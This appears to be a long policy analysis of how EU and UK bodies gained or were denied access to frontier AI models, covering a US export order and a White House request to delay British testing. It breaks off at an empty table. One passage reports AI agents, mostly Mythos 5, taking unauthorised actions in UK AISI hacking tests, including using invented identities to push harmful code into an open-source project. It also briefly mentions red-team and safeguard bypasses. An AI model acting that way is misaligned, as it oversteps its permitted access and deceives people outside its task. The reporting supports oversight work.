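Both companies released newer models in November, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, neither the companies nor the Commission had announced that ENISA or the AI Office had access to either model, and the press had not reported it. They may still have access, because an agency can start using a model without telling the press.

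ENISA may have access to Mythos 5.2. On 6 October Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the highest of three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program. Every tier now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so ENISA should be eligible for both if it moved with the other members. The AI Office is not known to be a Glasswing member, so it would have to apply for access or use its legal powers.

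The programme would in any case suit ENISA better than the AI Office. Government red teams, which are authorised to attack systems to find weaknesses, can apply for the middle tier. But the permitted uses are all security tasks, such as analysing malicious software or testing a network. No tier lists evaluating Claude's own safeguards, which is a large part of the AI Office's job.

### How OpenAI's case compares

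OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA was testing it by 10 September. The wait for Mythos was three or five months, which makes OpenAI look far more willing than Anthropic to work with the EU.

The gap is smaller if the comparison starts with each company's first offer. OpenAI and ENISA already had an arrangement by September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI made its offer by 11 May, and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. If ENISA received nothing from OpenAI before then, its first access took about two months to arrange. Anthropic took a little over three months from its offer, and the export order stopped it from supplying Mythos 5 for 18 days of that time.

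Still, the comparison shows that the developer's choice mattered. In May the Commission was asking both companies for access and could not compel either. OpenAI approached Brussels with an offer, while Anthropic made one only after the Commission had pressed it for weeks and sent officials to California. ENISA's staffing and the EU's legal powers were the same for both companies, so they cannot explain that difference.

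This is much weaker evidence that OpenAI trusted the EU more, or that Anthropic would have behaved differently with an ordinary model. Mythos has never been on general sale. OpenAI already had a category of vetted users for its hacking-capable models that included government partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June Anthropic was still designing a comparable scheme for Mythos 5, with no clear timeline. A European agency could therefore join OpenAI's existing scheme, while Anthropic had to negotiate individual terms.

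OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer access. While European politicians were criticising its main rival for refusing, the offer required little sacrifice and probably won OpenAI goodwill. A company that shares access for this reason may stop once the competitive advantage has gone. No one has disclosed which version of GPT-6 Astra ENISA is testing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI gave the agency deeper access than Anthropic did or only faster access.

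### The case for keeping EU bodies out, and the replies

In its April and June announcements, Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because people could use it for attacks. It gave no reason specific to EU bodies. Several have come up in the public debate, but the evidence that any of them guided Anthropic's decision is mostly circumstantial.

A leak would be serious, because someone who stole an ENISA employee's login could use Mythos to attack, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker almost as much as the model itself. Anthropic's security requirements and the talks on "secure access" show that it took this risk seriously, but there is no public record of it accusing EU bodies of being prone to leaks. It also accepted the same risk with about 200 other organisations. ENISA may be a more tempting target for foreign spies than a software company, but so are NATO, which Techzine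 lists as a Glasswing member, and the Australian Signals Directorate. The danger of leaks is a good reason to demand strict controls from ENISA, but it doesn't explain why an agency that met them should have to wait longer than the others.

Critics also doubt that the EU has people who can evaluate such a model. Ilves argues that the EU has legal authority but lacks a trusted body that can test sensitive models under conditions acceptable to companies and security agencies. In her view, Britain designed its institute for testing from the start, and the institute has close ties with the United States. According to The Decoder, the British institute has £100 million in public funding and can pay above standard government rates, while the AI Office struggled to fill senior posts in late 2025. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

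This argument is stronger for evaluation access than for user access. Glasswing partners joined to secure software, and a water company's supplier did not need an AI testing laboratory to qualify. Agencies also learn to evaluate models partly by evaluating them, so refusing an agency access until it has a track record could prevent it from ever building one. OpenAI evidently did not consider ENISA's lack of a track record disqualifying.

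A commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) agrees with Ilves about the weakness but objects to the position it leaves Europe in. It complains that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory for a place in Glasswing, and calls for an AI Office that can evaluate models' hacking abilities itself without relying on developers' claims. The EU has begun to build some of this. ENISA and the Commission are working on common terms for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The Commission also plans a separate evaluation capacity, covering cybersecurity, that should be running in 2027. Both would answer Ilves's objection, but the AI Office would still need the developer's agreement or a legal order to test a closed model.

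The complaint about slow EU procedure is partly fair. On 11 May the Commission had an offer from OpenAI but did not know which of its bodies would take it up. Three weeks later, when Anthropic made its own offer, the EU had no framework for secure access ready, although it had been asking for Mythos since April. The Decoder reports that hiring at the AI Office can take so long that candidates accept other jobs. But ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within a week of its release, so the EU can move quickly once terms exist. Anthropic and Washington also added delays, and the public record does not show who caused the longest one.

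Ilves also suggests that Anthropic may have kept Mythos in a closed preview to avoid bringing it under the AI Act. This is an inference about motive, and a simpler explanation fits the facts at least as well. Anthropic kept the model from the American public too, and it had already signed the EU's code of practice. Regulatory risk would not explain why the company later offered the model to an EU agency.

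The possible need for US approval has more documentary support than the other explanations. Anthropic wrote that its June expansion followed several weeks of working closely with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The White House had objected to an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government on access for others, including international partners.

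None of this shows that Washington delayed ENISA's access. Ilves believes that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies, but she cites no decision to exclude them. Britain tested Mythos Preview in April and Australia joined Glasswing in June, so any US objection did not apply to all foreign governments. The US role has since become explicit for the most sensitive work. Anthropic says that it reviews every application for Specialized Access, the tier to which it is moving Glasswing members, "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

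## The June 2026 export order that barred every foreign user

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The department lifted the order after 18 days but has not publicly given up the legal theory behind it, under which an official who logs in to an American model from Brussels receives a US export.

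### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had already tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald. But an administration official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. Both accounts may be accurate if the officials who objected had not done the testing.

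The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties if the company failed to comply.

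Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said it would obey the order but disagreed with it, and repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

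On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public, which helps explain why Mythos 5, the version with its hacking filters lifted, came back before the filtered version made for the public.

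In the same letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he also cited "significant progress" in intense daily talks.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Other developers therefore would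 not have known what changes to make to avoid similar controls.

### What American law means by an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology" (roughly, know-how).

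An export ordinarily means sending or taking one of these items out of the United States. A re-export is sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in its user or use within one foreign country. Anthropic would be exporting a model's weights if it sent a copy to a data centre in Ireland. If the Irish operator then sent the file to Germany, that would be a re-export, and the US rules would still apply.

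An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a French engineer in California reads controlled source code, for example, that counts as an export to France. "Foreign person" broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, wherever they are, and includes foreign organisations and governments.

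Much therefore depends on the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a foreigner who merely sees an item briefly has not necessarily received a release of its technology. Nor has one who could have accessed the technology but did not. The technology has to be revealed to the person. For example, an engineer may learn how to build a machine by reading its blueprints, but not by walking past it.

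### The letter and its two legal grounds

Most exporters find out whether they need a licence by looking up their product on a public control list. Adding something to that list usually takes time because BIS publishes a proposal and collects comments first. An is-informed letter takes effect at once. In it, BIS tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

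Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing broader public rules. Those letters dealt with specific counterparties that might be involved in weapons programmes, but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person, including those living in the United States.

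Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The power suits a worldwide restriction reasonably well because it applies to technologies rather than buyers. But the Act covers only exports, re-exports and transfers, so citing it does not settle whether a foreigner's use of a model counts as any of these.

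The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or be used for its work. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

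The department could fairly argue that a ban on logins from China alone would be easy to get around, because a Chinese agency could use a front company in a third country such as Belgium. But the same risk applies to almost any sensitive product, and the department does not normally respond by restricting sales to the whole world. Members of Congress also had questions about the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, described it as a significant new application of export powers and raised its consequences for other American developers.

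### Whether a model is controlled technology

The order depended on two new claims. The first was that an AI model is itself "technology" that the Commerce Department can control. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model this way, as distinct from its weights or source code.

The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a missile engine qualify because someone needs them to build the engine. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before this kind of AI model existed.

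Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration tried to control them through a published rule in January 2025. The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later, the control list had no entry for model weights that he could rely on.

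Controlling the weights would have affected almost none of Fable 5's users, since they never receive a copy, but it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that those staff included some of the researchers the company might need to fix whatever was worrying the government.

He also considers a narrower theory that would cover customers. A model's answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled equipment or software, for example for a cyberattack. The developer would clearly have released that answer to whoever asked for it. This argument seems more promising than treating the whole model as technology, but it does not match what the department did. Lutnick named the models, not any type of answer, and he did not say which controlled items the answers would help with. Most answers would have nothing to do with hacking.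 To justify a complete ban this way, the department would have to show that the filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

The Harvard essay mentions another possible defence for Anthropic, an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This defence looks weaker because, although Fable 5 had a very large number of users, Anthropic had not given any of them a copy.

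### Whether remote use is an export

The department also claimed that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. An official in Brussels who types a question gets back only the text of an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code.

BIS had addressed similar services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, its consistent position was that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, after the department had sent Anthropic a letter based on the opposite assumption. An agency can change how it reads its own rules, but a confidential letter to one company is an odd way to do it, since everyone else could still read the old opinions and had no official explanation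 of why they did not apply.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a copy trained on enough answers can do much of what the original can, selling answers might amount to gradually handing over the technology.

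The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations count only the release of source code as a deemed export. It would be hard to explain why access to a model should count as a release because the model might be distilled, when access to object code does not count as one even though the code might be reverse engineered.

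The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier than reverse engineering a large program, but distillation still takes a huge number of queries. The risk of distillation would be a reason to limit how much a customer can ask or to investigate suspicious accounts, and a much weaker reason to stop a cybersecurity agency from asking a few thousand questions about its own software.

### The bill that would change the answer

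Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access before the dispute. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy.

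Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that the department lacked the power it had used, since Congress would hardly need to grant the department a power it already had. The bill's Senate sponsors say in Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end an argument about whether it exists. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, says that it would "clarify" the bureau's authority.

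The House and Senate versions would affect a European agency very differently. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access "by a foreign person through a network connection" to any item under the Act's jurisdiction. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A login from Brussels could meet this definition, but the government would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

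The Senate version probably would not cover a Commission official using a finished model. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers only "foreign persons of concern", meaning governments, organisations and people from countries such as China, and only their use of cloud infrastructure, which means rented computing power. The official would not be from one of those countries and would not be renting computing power.

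The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and the House bill was awaiting action there too. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, before the House had voted. In Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), Chris McGuire said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Neither report mentions the Remote Access Security Act by name, and a rule about chips would not by itself settle the question about models.

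### The lawsuit

As far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also signalled it would seek an injunction to stop the administration from enforcing the order.

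Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as "integral" to building and running its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions. That argument may not help much against an order issued under the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption.

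Seven days later the department withdrew the order. There has been no public report since of a ruling or dismissal. A judge could well decide that there is nothing left to cancel, and so never rule on whether the department had the power it used. Legion might reply, correctly, that the government could issue the same order again at any time, but Legion would have to persuade the court that this was a real prospect.

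### Three invented requests

To see how the order would have affected European oversight, suppose that Anthropic had kept its models running for Americans and had received three requests in June.

Under the letter of 12 June, Anthropic would need a licence before an EU official in Brussels could log in to Mythos 5, because she is both a foreign person and abroad. It would also need one for an American colleague working in Brussels, since the letter covered any destination in the world. Anthropic, not the official, would have to apply, because the requirement was addressed to the company.

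The letter of 26 June would help her only if its annex listed her institution. The letter contained no general exemption for foreign governments, even allied ones. Anthropic described the approved group as "U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", so European authorities were very unlikely to be among them. If she asked for Fable 5 instead, no exemption applied to anyone until 30 June. The critics may be right that her login was never an export, but Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by acting on that view.

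Immigration status determines whether the order covers a French citizen who tests models for an American contractor in Virginia. If he has a green card, he is not a foreign person and Anthropic needs no licence. If he is on a temporary work visa, the department would treat his access as a deemed export to France. Greenberg Traurig warns that this could apply even if he never logged in to Claude and only used the contractor's own tool that sent requests to it.

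After 26 June, a French tester could use Mythos 5 if the annex listed his American employer, because the exemption covered the foreign employees of approved organisations. A French government agency had no such route. The tester still could not use Fable 5. A freelance tester might not have qualified for either model, because the letter referred to employees. A French tester employed by Anthropic itself would have lost access to both models on 12 June and regained only Mythos 5 two weeks later.

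If a European agency asked for a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre, Anthropic would need a licence under almost any reading of the letter, because it would be sending the model itself abroad. Of the three requests, this is the only one for which the department's critics would largely agree that a licence is needed. The exemption of 26 June would help only if the agency was on the list.

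Outside those 18 days, it is less clear whether Anthropic could send the weights to an EU agency. It may not need a specific licence today, because the rule that would have put the weights on the control list is not in force. It would still have to observe the usual bans on certain countries and users, and it would almost certainly refuse for its own security reasons. If it agreed, the department could stop the transfer with another letter before the agency had its servers ready. A developer could also face conflicting orders if such a letter barred access to a model that an EU access decision required it to open.

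### What outlasted the order

The withdrawal ended the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not change the regulations, and there is no public sign that the department has renounced the reasoning in its letter. The department could send a similar letter to any American developer, on the same two grounds and with immediate effect.

The department also does not appear to have published guidance on when access to a model needs a licence. Mayer Brown had suggested doing this through a temporary category on the control list, which would tell all developers which technical features concerned the government. The department did issue a rule on remote access in November, but it covers hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing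 power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not affect an EU agency that queries Claude.

The November rule requires a licence for the chips that go into the data centre, not for the customer's login. This may mean the department's lawyers are less sure of their power over remote use than they seemed in the June letter. Or they may have found chips easier to control, since a chip is clearly an item and someone has to ship it.

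The order may have been mainly about Anthropic. The Defense Department had named the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling it out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If that is right, other developers have less to fear from the precedent.

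But OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, without an export order. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and hoped for a repeatable process under the executive order of 2 June. Its decision shows that a developer would accept limits on a release without being ordered to, but doesn't prove that the Anthropic order frightened OpenAI, because the government had asked it directly.

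For a developer, refusing a foreign regulator or making it wait usually has few consequences, while giving it access could now lead to a dispute with Washington and, in the worst case, the loss of the product everywhere. After the withdrawal, the law no longer prevented Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 abroad, but the company first restored the model only to approved US organisations. That may have been caution, or its commitments to the government may have required it. Law firms were also advising business customers to be careful, and Greenberg Traurig told companies to map which of their foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly.

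Lawfare argues that the episode caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, and notes that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Foreign businesses can switch to such a supplier, but a regulator that has to judge the risks of Claude cannot do so by testing a Japanese model.

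## Britain's institute and the request to make it wait

UK AISI had no legal right to test Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but it had already published findings on both when ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026. That same month, the institute's early access to American models broke down because the White House had asked developers to withhold new ones from it. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

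### Early access by agreement

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced it that November at the Bletchley Park summit. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who took this as a sign that ministers no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. The narrower focus on hacking, weapons and loss of control probably suited the US government, which dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute four months later.

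The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, says that the institute has about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. CAISI was to receive about $10 million this year. These figures overstate Britain's advantage, because the £360 million probably covers several years and The Decoder puts the sum at only £100 million. But even £100 million spread over several years would comfortably exceed CAISI's budget. The institute pays up to £145,000 a year for posts below the most senior level, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

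OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to share frontier models with the institute before release, according to CEPA. In return, the institute finds weaknesses that they can fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. In 2026 the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the team passes such findings on to the developers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The report also describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other, so safeguards can improve a great deal when developers work on them.

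The institute's lack of power probably helped too, because a developer that shows it an embarrassing flaw does not risk a fine. The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. In return, it accepts large gaps in what its researchers learn, such as how developers train their best models.

Relations with the US government were also good. The two countries' institutes had worked together since 2024. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that the partnership was "very robust" and was based on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

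### The model that did not arrive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that, according to the FT, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

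Anthropic did not explain its decision, but one possible reason was an incident in the institute's tests. On 4 August UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to persuade a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in 9 of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model's hacking safeguards were off.

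Anthropic responded by pausing some outside hacking evaluations and tightening containment, eWeek reports. These measures could have delayed a British test of the next model, but they do not explain why American organisations received Mythos 5.1 on time, unless Anthropic trusted their test environments more, which it has not said.

In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. The institute had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving in practice, so it was unusually well placed to check whether the new model was really better, but it had no chance to do so before the launch.

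### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the evidence for the request is fairly strong.

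It is less clear how far the companies complied. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, given its handling of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Both had released further models on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

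The British government was careful in public. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with developers, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It also said, "These risks do not stop at national borders". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. He had helped set up the institute but had been its director only since August.

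Officials were less relaxed in private. They feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. Britain had no legal claim to the models, so it had little to gain from a public quarrel with the companies or the White House, which may explain why officials sounded calmer in public.

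### What a delay could protect

The administration official gave Politico two reasons for testing in the United States first. One was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and the other was "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some force. As with ENISA, each new group of users adds logins that an attacker could steal. Evaluators also tend to get the most dangerous version of a model, with its safeguards off. If a new model can find a serious flaw in, say, the software that runs American power stations, the US government has a good reason to want its own agencies to learn of it first. UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, so its findings might not stay within the institute.

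But a delay protects American systems only if somebody repairs them in the meantime. Securing a power grid means searching its software for flaws, writing patches and installing them at hundreds of companies, which can take far longer than testing what a model can do. If the White House meant that allies should wait until American systems were secure, the wait would have no obvious end. If it meant only that American testers should finish first, most of the repairs would still be unfinished when the British received the model.

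The request also does not distinguish between user access and evaluation access. There is a case for letting American utilities use a model to repair their software before foreign companies can. A foreign evaluator poses a much smaller risk, because it is a single organisation with at most a few dozen people on a given test, and its job is to find problems and report them to the developer. By September, Anthropic had also trusted UK AISI with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The institute was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model was for a time available only to selected American organisations.

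The September launches further weaken the security argument. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without prior testing by UK AISI. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "critical" for hacking ability and which the institute had tested before release. The official called US-first review "our policy with every new frontier model". Perhaps American agencies had finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before the institute tested it, in which case the policy could have applied to both models. But even then, the policy did not have to keep the institute from testing models before launch.

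Withholding a model from the institute after launch would protect even less if the model is on general sale, as Opus 5.5 is. The institute could buy an account, like customers in almost any country, but it would lack the reduced-safeguard version and the inside information it needs for a proper evaluation. Meanwhile, an attacker who had found a way around the filters would already be misusing the model.

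The second reason, that the companies are American, amounts to saying that the US should go first whatever the risk. This fits a view that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, set out after the Mythos 5.1 report. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes relying on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. UK AISI is an odd target for this suspicion because it has no regulatory powers, though its published findings could influence countries that do regulate.

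*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which the British defence think tank RUSI published in response to the June export order, objects more to how the United States makes such decisions than to its wish to go first. The paper accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to examine models and that developers can have good reasons to release them in stages. But it complains that the American criteria are secret, so a country that has to wait cannot tell why or argue its case. The same applies to the September request, which became public only because someone told Politico.

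### What it costs an ally

Britain's most direct loss was knowledge of a model that people in Britain could already use. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day as Mythos 5.1, and the two share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. A British criminal who got past Fable 5.1's filters would have had much of what Mythos 5.1 offers. The institute had only Fable 5.1, so it could not directly measure the abilities those filters block.

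The United States also loses from the exclusion. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If UK AISI starts late, developers are more likely to launch products with flaws that it would have found, and Americans use those products too. In July, after the export order, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had similarly argued that keeping allied safety institutes out does not prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI and weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to handle one together.

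Missing a single launch does less damage than it may seem. RUSI notes that pre-release tests are limited and cannot alone show how useful a model will be in a real operation, and the institute can still learn a lot from a model it receives late. The bigger risk is that developers get used to launching models before the institute has tested them.

### Testing at the same time

The two governments could probably have met most of the stated American aim by testing at the same time. Suppose a developer gives a model to US agencies on 1 October and plans to launch it on 31 October, using the full 30 days in the June executive order. Suppose also that UK AISI needs three weeks, about the longest continuous access that outside testers had to GPT-5.

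If the institute has to wait for the Americans to finish, it starts on launch day and reports on 21 November. The developer can then postpone the launch by three weeks, at some commercial cost, or launch without the British results. If both start on 1 October, the institute finishes on 22 October and the developer has nine days to fix what it found. If the Americans get a week's head start, the British results arrive on 29 October, only two days before the launch.

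Simultaneous testing would require the developer to support two groups of evaluators at once, and it would give more people access to the model while American agencies were still assessing it. The institute could reduce the risk from wider access by working on the developer's own servers, and it could agree to report any flaw in American infrastructure to Washington immediately. It would not need to see the NSA's classified threshold. The two institutes have tested models together before, so they would not have to develop a new method.

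With simultaneous testing, Washington would no longer be the only government that knew what a new model could do. Losing that position may matter more to it than the official's explanation suggests. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason to learn of it before anyone repairs it. There is no evidence that this motivated the request, but if it did, simultaneous testing would not have satisfied Washington.

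### The reversal and the November models

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give UK AISI early access to models without going against the administration's wishes. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). There is less public evidence for the reversal than for the original request, which a British official had confirmed.

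Later events broadly support the Telegraph's story, at least for Anthropic. The table shows what is known about the institute's access to the main models launched between September and November.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
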